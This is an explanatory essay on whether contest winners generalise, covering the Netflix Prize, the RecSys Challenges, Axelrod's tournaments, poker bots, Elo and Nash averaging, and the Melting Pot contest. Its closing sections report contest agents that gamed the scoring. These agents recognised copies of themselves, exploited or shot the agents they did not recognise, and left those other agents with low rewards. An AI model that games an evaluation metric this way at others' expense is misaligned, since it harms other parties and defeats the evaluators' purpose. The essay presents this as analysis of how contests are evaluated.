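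Judged against the four claims set out earlier, the winning blend did well on new data from the same source, as the test half showed. The claim about partners doesn't apply, because the contest had none. The blend failed in the use the host had in mind because the remaining gain was too small to justify the effort and accurate ratings had become less important, although its accuracy apparently didn't collapse on Netflix's own data. Nobody seems to have published a test of the full blend on a new task. The two simpler algorithms are general methods, and they worked in real use after Netflix adapted them. The blend was specialised but within the aim, because its lead over simpler entries came from optimising one metric on one fixed dataset, as the rules encouraged.

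### Boosted trees and deep networks

The best-known recommender contest since then is the RecSys Challenge, which accompanies the yearly ACM Conference on Recommender Systems. A different company usually supplies the data each year. For several years, the winners used quite different methods from those researchers were publishing.

Most published research on recommendation algorithms in the late 2010s used deep learning (neural networks with many layers), and nearly every paper reported that its new network beat older methods. Jannach, Moreira and Oldridge (2020), in *Why Are Deep Learning Models Not Consistently Winning Recommender Systems Competitions Yet?*, examined the top five entries in the challenges of 2017 to 2019. Only the 2018 runner-up relied entirely on deep learning.

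Most of the others relied on feature engineering and gradient boosting. Feature engineering means working out by hand which quantities might help, such as the distance between a job and the jobs a person has clicked on before. Gradient boosting builds a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the previous ones. The winners of 2020, who included Moreira and Oldridge, used more than 100 engineered features and blended three boosted-tree models. They tried neural networks on the text of the posts but left them out of the final entry.

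Jannach and colleagues consider several explanations. Contest data often covers only a few weeks, so a network has few actions to learn each user's tastes from, whereas a company can keep training on years of data. Networks also take longer to tune, and contests are short. Networks may pick up leakage faster, for instance when a host invents examples of items that users ignored and these differ from real ones in some obvious way. Lack of skill or equipment is less likely, since many of the top teams came from AI companies and knew deep learning well.

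The remaining explanation is that papers test methods less strictly than contests do. An academic researcher typically chooses the dataset, the metric and the competing methods, tunes those methods, and has access to the test data. In a contest, the host controls the data and the metric, and competitors tune their own entries to win. Jannach and colleagues cite several re-examinations in which published neural networks did not consistently beat properly tuned simpler methods.

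A contest is better evidence than a typical paper that one entry beats another on a given dataset, but it is weaker evidence about the methods in general, because teams also differ in skill, time spent and features. Comparisons within a team reduce this problem. The 2019 runner-up gave boosted trees and neural networks the same features, and the trees still did better, although features designed for trees may favor them.

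Neither the contests nor the papers settle which method works better for a company. Jannach and colleagues mention a live test in which a Google model that was partly a deep neural network led to 3.9% more app installations than a linear model using the same features. That is good evidence for Google's model, but Google did not compare it with well-tuned boosted trees.

The gap between the methods used in contests and in papers has since narrowed. ACM RecSys' *RecSys Challenge Winners* lists a mix of boosted trees and deep networks for 2021, boosted trees with a graph neural network for 2022, and transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) for the industry winners of 2023 and 2024.

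The 2025 contest was a harder test of generality. Entrants had to turn each shopper's history into a single list of numbers useful for several prediction tasks, some of which the organisers kept hidden. According to Synerise's *RecSys Challenge 2025* (2025), 416 teams took part. The runner-up, described in *Encode Me If You Can* (2025), combined neural sequence models with older techniques and hand-made features. The fourth-placed entry, described by Makeev, Andreev and colleagues in *Blending Sequential Embeddings, Graphs, and Engineered Features* (2025), used a similar mixture. Hand-made features evidently remained useful even when entrants didn't know all the tasks.

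### A contest with live users

These contests normally score entries on historical data, which researchers call offline evaluation. The 2017 RecSys Challenge also included an online evaluation, in which real people received the entrants' recommendations. XING, a professional networking site with about 18 million users, hosted the contest, and entrants had to decide which users to notify about a new job posting.

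Deldjoo and Elahi (2017), in *RecSys Challenge 2017*, report that 103 teams took part in the offline stage. The organisers invited the top 25 to the online stage, and 18 of them sent recommendations to more than 900,000 users. The offline stage only decided which teams were invited, and the team that won the online stage won the contest.

Both stages used the same scoring rules. An entry earned 1 point for a click, 5 for a bookmark or reply and 20 if a recruiter showed interest in the user, and it lost 10 if the user deleted the recommendation. These points doubled for users with paid accounts. Each posting that got at least one positive response also earned a bonus of 25 points, or 50 if the employer had paid to promote it. The first click on a promoted posting could therefore earn 51 points, and the next click only 1.

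In the online stage, teams received new users and postings every day for five weeks. They could recommend at most one job to each user, and the organisers added up each team's two best weeks. Volkovs, Yu and Poutanen (2017), in *Content-based Neighbor Models for Cold Start in Recommender Systems*, give the top five teams in each stage:

| Place | Offline | Score | Online | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
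| 1 | layer6.ai | 75,782 | layer6.ai | 10,963 |
| 2 | Lunatic Goats | 71,372 | Lunatic Goats | 9,741 |
| 3 | Hushpar | 61,427 | chome | 9,648 |
| 4 | rho | 59,461 | rho | 9,536 |
| 5 | Get all the data | 57,043 | leavingseason | 9,173 |

The offline ranking predicted the top of the online ranking very well. The winner's lead grew from 6% offline to 13% online, and the winner came first in four of the five weeks. The order further down is less certain. Fifth-placed leavingseason scored more than rho over all five weeks, so ranking the teams by that score would have swapped them.

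This agreement covers only teams with good offline scores. The others never reached live users, so nobody knows whether some of them would have done well. The two teams that disappeared from the top five may have done worse online or may not have taken part. Agreement was also more likely because entries that optimised clicks and replies offline were then tested on the same metric. That metric did not measure whether people found suitable jobs, and an annoying notification lowered a team's score only if the person deleted it.

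Teams could also improve during the online stage. In *Practical Lessons for Job Recommendations in the Cold-Start Scenario*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017) report that the team leavingseason ranked sixth in the first two weeks, when its members ran their programs by hand. They then automated this, which let them submit 12 hours earlier each day, and added features for career level and location. The team finished second in each of the last two weeks. Its final position therefore reflects engineering as well as the quality of its original model.

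Daily deadlines seem to have discouraged the kind of blend that won the Netflix Prize. Lian and colleagues used a single boosted-tree model, giving up an improvement of about 1.5%, because a blend would have made the system slower and more complex. The winners, Volkovs and colleagues, blended only two models and say that one would have been enough to win the offline stage. For the online stage, they retrained the same model on new data and could produce a day's recommendations in at most an hour and a half. Their general method worked in live use, at least by the measure XING chose.

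### Why logged data mislead

Historical data records only how people reacted to what the old system showed them. This limitation affected the model that Lian and colleagues trained. They first used jobs that users had seen and then ignored or deleted as examples of bad recommendations, and the model scored 1,502 on a tenth of the offline test. It scored 5,089 when they used randomly chosen pairs of users and jobs instead, and 7,286 with a more careful sampling scheme.

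The ignored jobs were poor examples of irrelevant jobs because XING's recommender had already chosen them as fairly relevant. A model trained only on these had no examples of clear mismatches, such as a nursing job offered to an accountant, so it could not learn to reject them.

The same problem affects the test. Suppose a film service has 1,000 members and shows film A to 900 of them, chosen at random, and film B to the other 100. If 20% of those shown A play it and 40% of those shown B do, the log contains 180 plays of A and 40 of B. An offline test that counts recorded plays would favour a system that recommends A to everyone, even though showing everyone B would have produced about 400 plays, compared with about 200 for A.

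Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say the major drawback of Netflix's offline tests is the assumption that members would have behaved the same way whatever the system had recommended. The more a new algorithm differs from the current one, the less likely it is to get credit for its recommendations. A contest scored on records of past behaviour can therefore penalise the most original entries.

One remedy is to divide each recorded play by the probability that the system showed the film. In the example, this gives 180 / 0.9 = 200 plays for A and 40 / 0.1 = 400 for B, the correct totals if each film were shown to everyone. This is a simple form of counterfactual or off-policy evaluation. Jeunen (2019) sees much room for improvement in this area in *Revisiting Offline Evaluation for Implicit-Feedback Recommender Systems*. The method requires a system that chooses partly at random and records the probabilities.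 If the old system never showed film B, no formula can recover how people would have reacted. If it showed B very rarely, the estimate depends on only a few plays.

A further problem with the Netflix Prize was that a lower rating error does not always mean a better recommendation. Suppose a member would give three films 5, 4 and 2 stars. One system predicts 4.4, 4.6 and 2, for an RMSE of about 0.5, and recommends the four-star film. Another predicts 4, 3 and 1, for an RMSE of 1, but recommends the five-star film. RMSE also counts errors on films that the service would never recommend.

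Small gains in RMSE could still matter. Yehuda Koren, a member of the winning team, argued during the contest that a 1% improvement noticeably changes which ten films a system recommends to a person. But the new list may not be better, and people are poor judges of which list is. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe two lists of shows similar to *House of Cards*. The list that looked more relevant, and included the original British series, did worse with real members.

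### How well do offline and online results agree?

Netflix tests changes on real members with A/B tests, which assign people at random to different versions of the service and compare what they do. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say these tests typically run for two to six months. When about half of members stay subscribed, Netflix needs roughly 2 million people per version to detect a change of 0.1 percentage points in that share. It therefore uses offline tests to decide which algorithms to A/B test, but doesn't find them as predictive of A/B results as it would like.

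Few contest hosts could offer tests on that scale, and *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes online evaluation as still largely out of reach for academics. Researchers can run smaller studies. In *Contrasting offline and online results when evaluating recommendation algorithms*, Stella, Rossetti and Zanker (2016) collected offline and online data from the same group of people and found that the two rankings of algorithms clearly contradicted each other. The offline and online rankings did agree at the top of the XING contest, so agreement in one setting does not guarantee agreement in another.

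In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) tested how offline metrics relate to customer behavior in a large live experiment at OTTO, a German online shop. They used a single neural network with an adjustable balance between competing offline metrics, and gave different groups of customers recommendations with different balances. They found significant relationships between offline metrics and clicks, purchases after a click, and units sold. A contest host with a live service could run such an experiment before choosing a metric, although the results from one shop may not apply to another.

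Online tests can also pick the wrong algorithm. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) shows that they can do so more often than offline evaluation, even though they measure each algorithm more accurately. The reason is that a choice between two algorithms depends only on the difference between their scores. If the two measurements have standard errors s₁ and s₂ and correlation r, the standard error of the difference is

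√(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂).

In an A/B test, different people see each algorithm, so the correlation between the errors in the two estimates, r, is about 0. If both standard errors are 1, the difference has a standard error of about 1.4. Suppose an offline method is twice as noisy, with standard errors of 2, but evaluates both algorithms on the same log, so that r is 0.9. The standard error of the difference is then only about 0.9, because most of the chance error is shared and cancels out, as it does when similar contest entries are scored on the same test set.

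The paper uses this to improve A/B tests by comparing each algorithm, on shared data, with a hypothetical one halfway between the two. Sharing data reduces noise but doesn't correct the bias in a log that systematically favours the old system's choices. An offline contest with millions of test items may therefore rank entries very consistently but in the wrong order for live users.

Language models offer another way to strengthen the offline stage. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes a method in which a model uses a user's past likes and dislikes to predict which of two lists of recommendations that user would prefer. The method can evaluate items that the old system never showed, for which logs contain no data. But it assumes that people will want more of what resembles their earlier favourites, so it might undervalue a recommender that is good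 at surprising them. The paper presents the method as a way to choose candidates for live tests, not as a replacement for those tests.

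## Do tournament winners still win against different opponents?

A round-robin tournament tests each entry against all the others, whereas a recommender contest uses the same test data whoever enters. A tournament's ranking can therefore change when one team joins or drops out, even if the other teams don't change their code. Tit-for-tat, the most famous tournament winner, usually keeps first place when researchers add a few opponents, but loses it in larger or noisier fields.

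The game it won is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, at the same time, to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets nothing. Suppose each pair of programs plays ten rounds. One program always defects. Another plays tit-for-tat, which means that it cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Their totals depend on whom they meet:

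| Opponent | Always-defect scores | Tit-for-tat scores |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 50 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | 14 | 30 |
| Always defects | 10 | 9 |

Always-defect averages 34.8 points and tit-for-tat 25.8 against six unconditional cooperators, two tit-for-tat players and two defectors. If five of the cooperators switch to tit-for-tat, always-defect averages only 16.8. Tit-for-tat still averages 25.8, because it earns 30 points against either a cooperator or a copy of itself. With two defectors in the field, always-defect scores higher than tit-for-tat whenever at least four of the other eight opponents are unconditional cooperators.

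### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod held the first well-known tournament of this kind and published the results in 1980. Fourteen researchers submitted programs, and Axelrod added one that moved at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. Tit-for-tat won with an average of 504 points per game, compared with the 600 that constant mutual cooperation would have earned.

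Tit-for-tat won narrowly. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reprint the full table of scores, in which the runner-up averaged 500. Against the ninth-placed program, by Graaskamp, tit-for-tat scored 597 and the runner-up 310. Without Graaskamp's program, the runner-up would have averaged 514 and won, with tit-for-tat on 498. Axelrod knew about this sort of effect and called Graaskamp's program and one other "kingmakers".

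Rapoport and colleagues also divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and had the group winners meet in a final. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these tournaments, the original runner-up won 30%, and the program that had come sixth won 25%.

This result probably reflects the known game length more than any general weakness of tit-for-tat. Both of the more successful programs beat tit-for-tat by 600 points to 595, which is the score when two players cooperate for 198 rounds and one then defects in the last two. Entrants could plan this ending because they knew every game lasted 200 rounds. Those few points mattered in a final between programs that otherwise cooperated.

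Tit-for-tat's win also depended on how Axelrod scored the tournament. It defects only in reply, so it can never outscore the opponent it is playing, and it would have come last if Axelrod had counted games won instead of points.

Tit-for-tat won again in Axelrod's second tournament, which concealed the length of the games and pitted it against mostly new opponents. But its first win had helped to create a favourable field. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports that the 62 entrants were able to learn from the first round's results. Many of them designed their programs to resemble tit-for-tat or to cooperate well with programs like it, according to *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025).

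Knight and colleagues got the surviving code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times, because some of the programs make random choices. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repetitions. Otto Borufsen's program, which came third in the original tournament, won 31%, so it might have won the original with different random numbers. Danny Champion's program, the original runner-up, fell to 12th. Its code had a bug that could carry information over from one game to the next, though it is unclear whether this affected the 1980 result.

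The researchers then added newcomers to the original field, choosing from 209 strategies in an open-source library. Tit-for-tat won 85% of the tournaments with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. So it usually still wins when most of its opponents come from the original field.

Tit-for-tat did lose first place under bigger changes. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves at random, Borufsen's program came tenth and tit-for-tat finished below it. An accidental defection can start a long exchange of retaliation between two tit-for-tat players, and Borufsen's program could end such exchanges. In a field of all 272 strategies, with no moves flipped, Borufsen's program was the best of the original entries but only 16th overall. When 5% of moves were flipped in that larger field, though, one of the original entries came third. Some of the 1980 entrants had apparently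 written programs that were too elaborate for the tournament they entered but well suited to a harder one. Knight and colleagues add that testing these programs with random flips is a little unfair, because many entrants would have prepared for them if the rules had mentioned them.

A tournament with many opponents can also be a less thorough test than it seems. Axelrod found that a program's scores against only five of the entries explained 98% of the variation in overall scores, so the other opponents added very little information. Knight and colleagues got 96% in their reproduction.

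### What do winning strategies share?

In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) tested strategies against many different sets of opponents. They drew 11,400 groups from a collection of 195 strategies, each with a random number of players between 3 and 195. Each group played four tournaments: one with games of fixed length, one with noise, one in which games could end at any moment, and one with both noise and uncertain endings. They ranked each strategy by its typical position, on a scale from 0 for first place to 1 for last.

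*A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, gives tit-for-tat a median normalized rank of 0.34 in the fixed-length tournaments, which means it typically finished ahead of about two thirds of its opponents. The best strategy had a median of 0.007. Glynatsi and colleagues found that the winners of earlier tournaments were no longer among the top strategies, and suggest that their designers had tested them against too narrow a range of opponents.

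Axelrod had advised entrants not to defect first, to reciprocate both cooperation and defection, not to envy the opponent's score, and not to be too clever. The larger study supports the first two pieces of advice, though retaliation should be quick when games are short and more forgiving when there is noise. The study contradicts the other two. Many winners were complicated programs, and many were "a little bit envious", taking advantage of weak opponents while cooperating with strong ones.

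Winners also tended to cooperate about as often as the average player in their tournament. This may help explain tit-for-tat's early success, since a program that copies its opponents ends up close to the average. The finding also means that the right amount of cooperation depends on the other entrants.

Ten of the 15 best strategies in the fixed-length tournaments were trained by computer against strategies in the same library, so their high ranks are partly results on training data. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, which introduced these trained strategies, reports that tit-for-tat never won in 50,000 repetitions of a 176-strategy tournament. This is strong evidence that tit-for-tat isn't the best strategy against these opponents, but weaker evidence that the trained strategies would beat new ones.

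Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that no single strategy does well in every setting, though a program trained with random noise came fairly close, ranking in the top four in all four kinds of tournament. They also found that training with noise produced better generalists. Some strategies trained under narrow conditions beat these generalists under those conditions but did worse elsewhere.

### Entries that recognised one another

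For the 20th anniversary of Axelrod's work, organisers held a new tournament in 2004. They added noise and invited researchers to enter more than one program each. A team from the University of Southampton won by entering programs that worked together. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, explain how their programs played:

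1. Every program begins with a fixed sequence of moves, which serves as a password.
2. When two ordinary members of the team recognise each other, they cooperate for the rest of the game.
3. When an ordinary member recognises the team's leader, it keeps cooperating while the leader defects, which gives the leader 5 points a round and the member nothing.
4. Against outsiders, ordinary members always defect, which holds down the scores of the leader's rivals. The leader plays tit-for-tat.

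The tournament had 223 programs. Rogers and colleagues say they entered four teams of 28, although a press report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is tit-for-tat the best strategy in games?* (2004) puts the number of Southampton programs at 60. Their winning leader scored 13% more than the best program from outside the team.

The team ran its own simulations with a leader, four ordinary members helping it, and 18 outside programs, with one move in ten flipped. The leader averaged 2.57 points a round, compared with 2.10 for a plain tit-for-tat program among the outsiders. The leader also played tit-for-tat against outsiders, so its advantage came from its teammates. When the 18 outsiders played without the team's programs, tit-for-tat came sixth.

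The organisers of a follow-up tournament in 2005 allowed at most 20 programs per institution. By then other entrants had copied the idea, and in the noise-free event different teams took three of the top four places. Southampton won the noisy event by 5%. Its programs used an error-correcting code, a method from telecommunications that let them recognise the password even when noise flipped some of the moves.

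Some researchers proposed removing the lowest-scoring program after each round-robin, to eliminate the helpers that sacrifice their own points to raise their leader's score. This works moderately well without noise, but Rogers and colleagues found that when noise makes some moves go wrong, the helpers are not the lowest scorers. Most programs have trouble maintaining cooperation after such errors, whereas teammates that have recognised each other ignore them, and gain more points from this than they give up to the leader. In simulations that repeatedly removed the program with the lowest total so far, a team of three or more won every time.

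Critics complained that the Southampton entry violated the spirit of a game in which the two prisoners cannot communicate. But the organisers had asked for multiple entries to stimulate new research, so the win was specialised but consistent with the contest's aim. It still provides almost no evidence of how the winning program would do among unrelated programs. The same trick could work in any contest where an entrant's agents meet copies of themselves, including Melting Pot.

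### Poker bots and their worst opponent

Poker researchers have measured how badly a successful entry can lose to an opponent it didn't face in the contest. The Annual Computer Poker Competition ranked programs for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em by having them play one another. The best programs aimed for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In two-player poker, one player's gain is the other's loss, so an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average against any opponent if the players alternate positions.

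The full game is too large to solve, so each bot solved a simplified version. This version grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes, and the bot matched each real situation to the nearest simplified one. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) tested how far the resulting play was from an equilibrium. A bot's exploitability is the average amount it would lose to the opponent best suited to beating it.

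The local best response method has access to the bot's strategy. It starts by treating all the hands the bot might hold as equally likely. After each of the bot's actions, it updates these probabilities based on how often the bot would act that way with each hand. It then picks the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming for simplicity that nobody will bet again. The method follows the rules of poker, so whatever it wins is a lower bound on what the best possible opponent would win against the bot.

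The results are in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand:

| Bot | Result in the 2016 contest | Loss to local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Baby Tartanian8 | First | Not tested |
| Slumbot | Second, losing 12 per hand to the winner | 4,020 |
| Act1 | Third, losing 17 per hand on average to the other two | 3,302 |

A player who folds every hand loses 750, less than a quarter of what either bot lost against a well-prepared opponent. Two earlier contest bots from the University of Alberta lost even more, over 4,700 each. Most of the losses came from grouping hands together, not from restricting the bets.

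Slumbot's measured weakness (its exploitability) is more than 300 times the margin by which it lost to the contest winner. The contest could not reveal this weakness because its leading bots had similar designs and none was built to exploit another's mistakes. Exploitability doesn't predict contest results either, since Act1 was less exploitable than Slumbot but lost to it.

Local best response is given the bot's exact strategy for every hand, which no entrant in the contest had, so the losses show what could happen against opponents who had studied the bot thoroughly. The method can also miss weaknesses. Lisý and Bowling tested it against a bot that did not group hands, and limited it to the bet sizes the bot used. The method lost 536 per hand, although a perfect opponent under the same limit would have won 90. When allowed more bet sizes, it won 2,403 per hand.

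### Trading agents in other combinations

In the supply-chain game of the Trading Agent Competition, several agents run rival computer manufacturers, buying parts from the same suppliers and selling to the same customers. In *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*, Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2007) accept that success in the tournament is evidence of an agent's quality, but point out that a tournament follows only "one particular path of combinations" of agents. Ten agents can fill six seats in 5,005 ways, counting those in which several seats hold copies of the same agent.

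The researchers took agents that had competed in 2005 and 2006 and ran them in many more combinations. This approach, called empirical game-theoretic analysis, derives the model of a game by simulating it instead of writing it down in advance (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, 2024). For each combination, the analyst records each agent's average profit and checks whether any team would have earned more by using a different agent. If no team would have, the combination is an equilibrium among the agents tested. The analyst can then rank all the agents by how well they do against that combination and compare this ranking with the tournament's. For the 2005 agents, the simulations showed interactions that had not appeared in the tournament.

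One agent can change the results of a whole field. In the 2003 contest, rival agents were buying parts very aggressively. *Strategic Interactions in a Supply Chain Game*, by the team behind the agent Deep Maize, describes how Deep Maize neutralised this with a pre-emptive strategy that raised its own profits and those of the other agents. An agent's profit in a game with Deep Maize was therefore a poor guide to its profit in a game without it. In *An analysis of the 2004 supply chain management Trading Agent Competition*, Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2006) found that a new strategy of blocking other agents' access to suppliers at the start of the game was pivotal in the 2004 finals.

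### Cycles and copies

A single ranking can also mislead when play is non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. If A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, the best strategy depends on how common each opponent is.

Elo ratings, which chess players use, cannot represent such a circle. Each player i has one number, θᵢ, and the predicted chance that i beats j is

1 / (1 + 10^((θⱼ − θᵢ)/400)).

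Elo ratings make the higher-rated player the favourite, so they cannot represent a cycle in which A is the favourite against B, B against C, and C against A. A's rating would have to be higher than itself. This limitation also matters outside chess. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) mentions that Chatbot Arena, a site that compares language models, has used Elo ratings.

Both Elo ratings and plain averages change when someone adds copies of an existing opponent. Suppose that three more teams enter B, so that the field has one A, four Bs and one C. Counting a draw as half a win, the results are:

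| Strategy | Average with one of each | Average with four Bs | Elo with four Bs | Nash average in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | +210 | 50% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| C | 50% | 20% | −210 | 50% |

A has taken the lead without improving. The Elo ratings, fitted to all the results, now predict that A would beat C 92% of the time, but A always loses to C.

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging as a remedy in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). The method finds an equilibrium mixture of the entries, meaning one against which no entry scores better than 50%, and then scores each entry by its average result against that mixture. In this example, the mixture is one third each of A, B and C, and each strategy scores 50% against it.

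With four Bs in the field, the copies split B's third of the mixture, at one twelfth each. Every strategy still meets a B a third of the time, so the scores don't change. A team also couldn't gain by entering many weak programs that lose to A, B and C, because those programs would have no weight in the mixture. The method can treat test tasks as opponents too, which prevents ten nearly identical tasks from counting ten times. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that Nash averaging rediscovered maximal lotteries, an older idea from voting theory.

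A more elaborate version of Elo gives each player several numbers and can represent cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. But *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that people can still manipulate it by adding copies of players.

### Objections to using an equilibrium

Nash averaging works for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. When such a game has several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. In games where both players can gain, different equilibria may give opposite rankings.

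The ten-round prisoner's dilemma, for example, has more than one equilibrium if the only programs are always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and always-defect. When everyone defects, each player gets 10 points, and switching to tit-for-tat would give only 9. When everyone plays tit-for-tat, each gets 30, and switching to always-defect would give only 14. Both are therefore equilibria, but always-defect ranks first against the all-defect population and last against the tit-for-tat population. An organiser of a cooperation contest would have to choose between them, and the mathematics alone doesn't determine which. According to *Deviation Ratings*, which proposes a new way to extend equilibrium ratings to such games, an earlier extension did not guarantee that adding copies would leave the ratings unchanged.

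Equilibrium scores can also change greatly after a small change in one win rate. Suppose A always beats B and B always beats C, as before, but C beats A only 51% of the time. All three still have a Nash average of 50%. If C's win rate against A falls to 49%, A no longer loses to anyone, and the equilibrium consists of A alone. Every strategy's score is then its result against A, so B drops from 50% to zero even though it still always beats C. A thousand games between A and C would not reliably distinguish 49% from 51%.

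*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* raises a related objection, that the method may assess agents on only a few of the many available tasks. It also objects that organisers can no longer give important tasks more weight. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* concedes that Nash averaging takes control away from the user, and recommends it mainly for diverse collections of agents and tasks.

Real populations are seldom in equilibrium. Many entrants in Axelrod's tournaments would have done better with another strategy, and the same would be true in most groups of people or companies. If many teams really do use B, the extra copies reflect the opponents A will meet, so A's 80% is a better forecast of how it will do than its Nash average of 50%. A host who knows which opponents an agent will meet should weight the results accordingly. Nash averaging is more useful when the number of copies is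 an accident of who happened to enter, but it can only reweight the opponents in the field. To find out how the winner would do against a kind of opponent that nobody entered, the organisers would have to supply one themselves.

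## Did winners of cooperation contests cooperate with strangers?

The organisers of the 2023 Melting Pot contest wanted agents that cooperate with strangers, so they supplied the other players themselves and tested every entry alongside agents its designers had never seen. The leading entries scored well, but several of them, including the winner, did so partly by recognising their own copies and treating all other agents as rivals.

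### The Melting Pot contest

Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report that more than 600 people took part, in over 100 teams. The organisers chose four substrates in which players gain from cooperating but can also gain at one another's expense:

| Substrate | Players | How players earn reward | Some of the strangers in the public scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | Collect "cooperate" or "defect" resources, then meet another player | Bots that always cooperate; bots that retaliate forever after one defection |
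| Clean Up | 7 | Eat apples, which grow only if someone cleans the river | Altruists; free riders; bots that clean if others do |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Eat berries, which ripen faster if their colour is the dominant one | Populations that plant only red or only green |
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Claim walls and hold on to them | Aggressors; bots that do nothing |

Resident scenarios, where copies of one team's agent are the majority, test whether the copies keep cooperating when strangers join them, such as a free rider that eats apples and never cleans. In visitor scenarios, the copies are the minority and have to adapt to the strangers' behavior, such as taking turns at cleaning.

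Entrants did not know how many copies of their agent would take part, and that number can determine how much harm a behavior does. One player who never cleans hardly affects the river, but if none of the seven players clean it, none of them can eat.

The contest had three phases:

| Phase | Scenarios | Teams | Teams above the best baseline | What entrants could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 73 | 8 | Scores and the background agents' code |
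| Practice | 12 of the 51 held-out | 23 | 8 | Scores only, for ten days |
| Final | All 51 held-out | 23 | 8 | Nothing until the end |

For the final, each team picked up to three of its earlier submissions, and the organisers ran each one 80 times per scenario. The score was the average reward of the focal agents, rescaled so that anything above 1 beat the best baseline.

Entrants had therefore received feedback on nearly a quarter of the final scenarios. If the development phase's limit of two submissions a day still applied, each team could submit about 20 times, probably too few for much adaptive overfitting.

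By the contest's own measure, the best entries generalized to unseen partners. The leading teams' confidence intervals barely overlapped, and the ranking stayed the same when the organizers discarded the best and worst quarters of the runs.

### How the winner played

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate program by hand for each substrate instead of training its agents. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the programs in detail.

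In Territory: Rooms, the agents start by turning around and firing a beam normally used to claim walls. A neighbour that doesn't do the same must be a stranger. Copies that meet later identify themselves by firing the beam again. Any player that fires it more than eight times must also be a stranger, because a copy signals only once to each of the eight other players.

The agents then claim walls, including those that strangers have already claimed. From time step 70, they break through walls to reach more territory. When they can get to a stranger, they try to shoot it, preferably while its weapon is recharging. Players eliminated by shooting do not return to the game.

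In Clean Up, the agents walk to the west wall and line up. At time step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the rest only eat apples. One cleaner also goes off to eat if it has recently seen at least two other players in the water, and the other does so if it has seen at least three. The copies thus divide the work without communicating, but if strangers are willing to clean, the copies leave much of the cleaning to them.

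The program for Allelopathic Harvest is harder to judge. Its agents replant berries in red and zap players who are marked as green. That could be bullying or a way of enforcing a useful convention, since everyone's berries ripen faster when one colour dominates.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents collect the cooperative resource only when they can't see any of the resource that stands for defection. They don't try to recognise copies of themselves, so they also defect against one another. This may explain why the organisers rated the winner among the weakest of the entries they profiled in this game.

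The appendix describes five of the top entries, three of which used some kind of recognition signal. Team monkey_king also had its agents line up in Clean Up and assigned roles based on how many copies had arrived. Team rookie wanted its agents to turn themselves blue, an unpopular color, in Allelopathic Harvest so that they wouldn't shoot one another, but it had mixed up the codes for red and blue and noticed only on the last day.

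MeltingTeam, which used reinforcement learning, thought the ideal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with copies and defect against everyone else. The team couldn't find a way to tell copies from other agents using the images, so it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone, including strangers. This scored better on average than always defecting.

### High scores and worse-off strangers

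Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", and they measure social welfare as all players' total reward. But the contest score included only the focal agents' reward. The organisers tried to correct for this by choosing scenarios in which an agent could achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. Cooperation is therefore one way to do well in these scenarios, but there may be others.

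Suppose three players in Territory: Rooms hold ten walls each, and each wall is worth one point. Two players are copies of the same agent, and the third is a stranger. If nobody attacks, the copies average 10 points. If the copies shoot the stranger and split its walls, they average 15, but the stranger gets nothing and the three players' total is still at most 30.

In one of the organisers' videos, two focal agents kill the only background agent and then share the territory peacefully. The appendix describes focal agents in Clean Up that formed a line to find their copies, got a reciprocating stranger to start cleaning, and then ate apples themselves.

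The organisers found that high-scoring teams among the top 12 often left the background agents with low rewards. The problem was worst among the hand-written entries. The organisers had assumed that reinforcement learning agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background agents, and they had not planned for hand-written agents. An agent that trains only with copies of itself presumably has no chance to learn to recognise strangers, while a programmer who has read the scoring rules knows whose reward counts.

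Reinforcement learning was not a complete safeguard, though. Tess-v1, another of the five teams in the appendix, trained its agents with a reward of 1 for killing another agent in Territory: Rooms and only 0.75 for capturing a wall.

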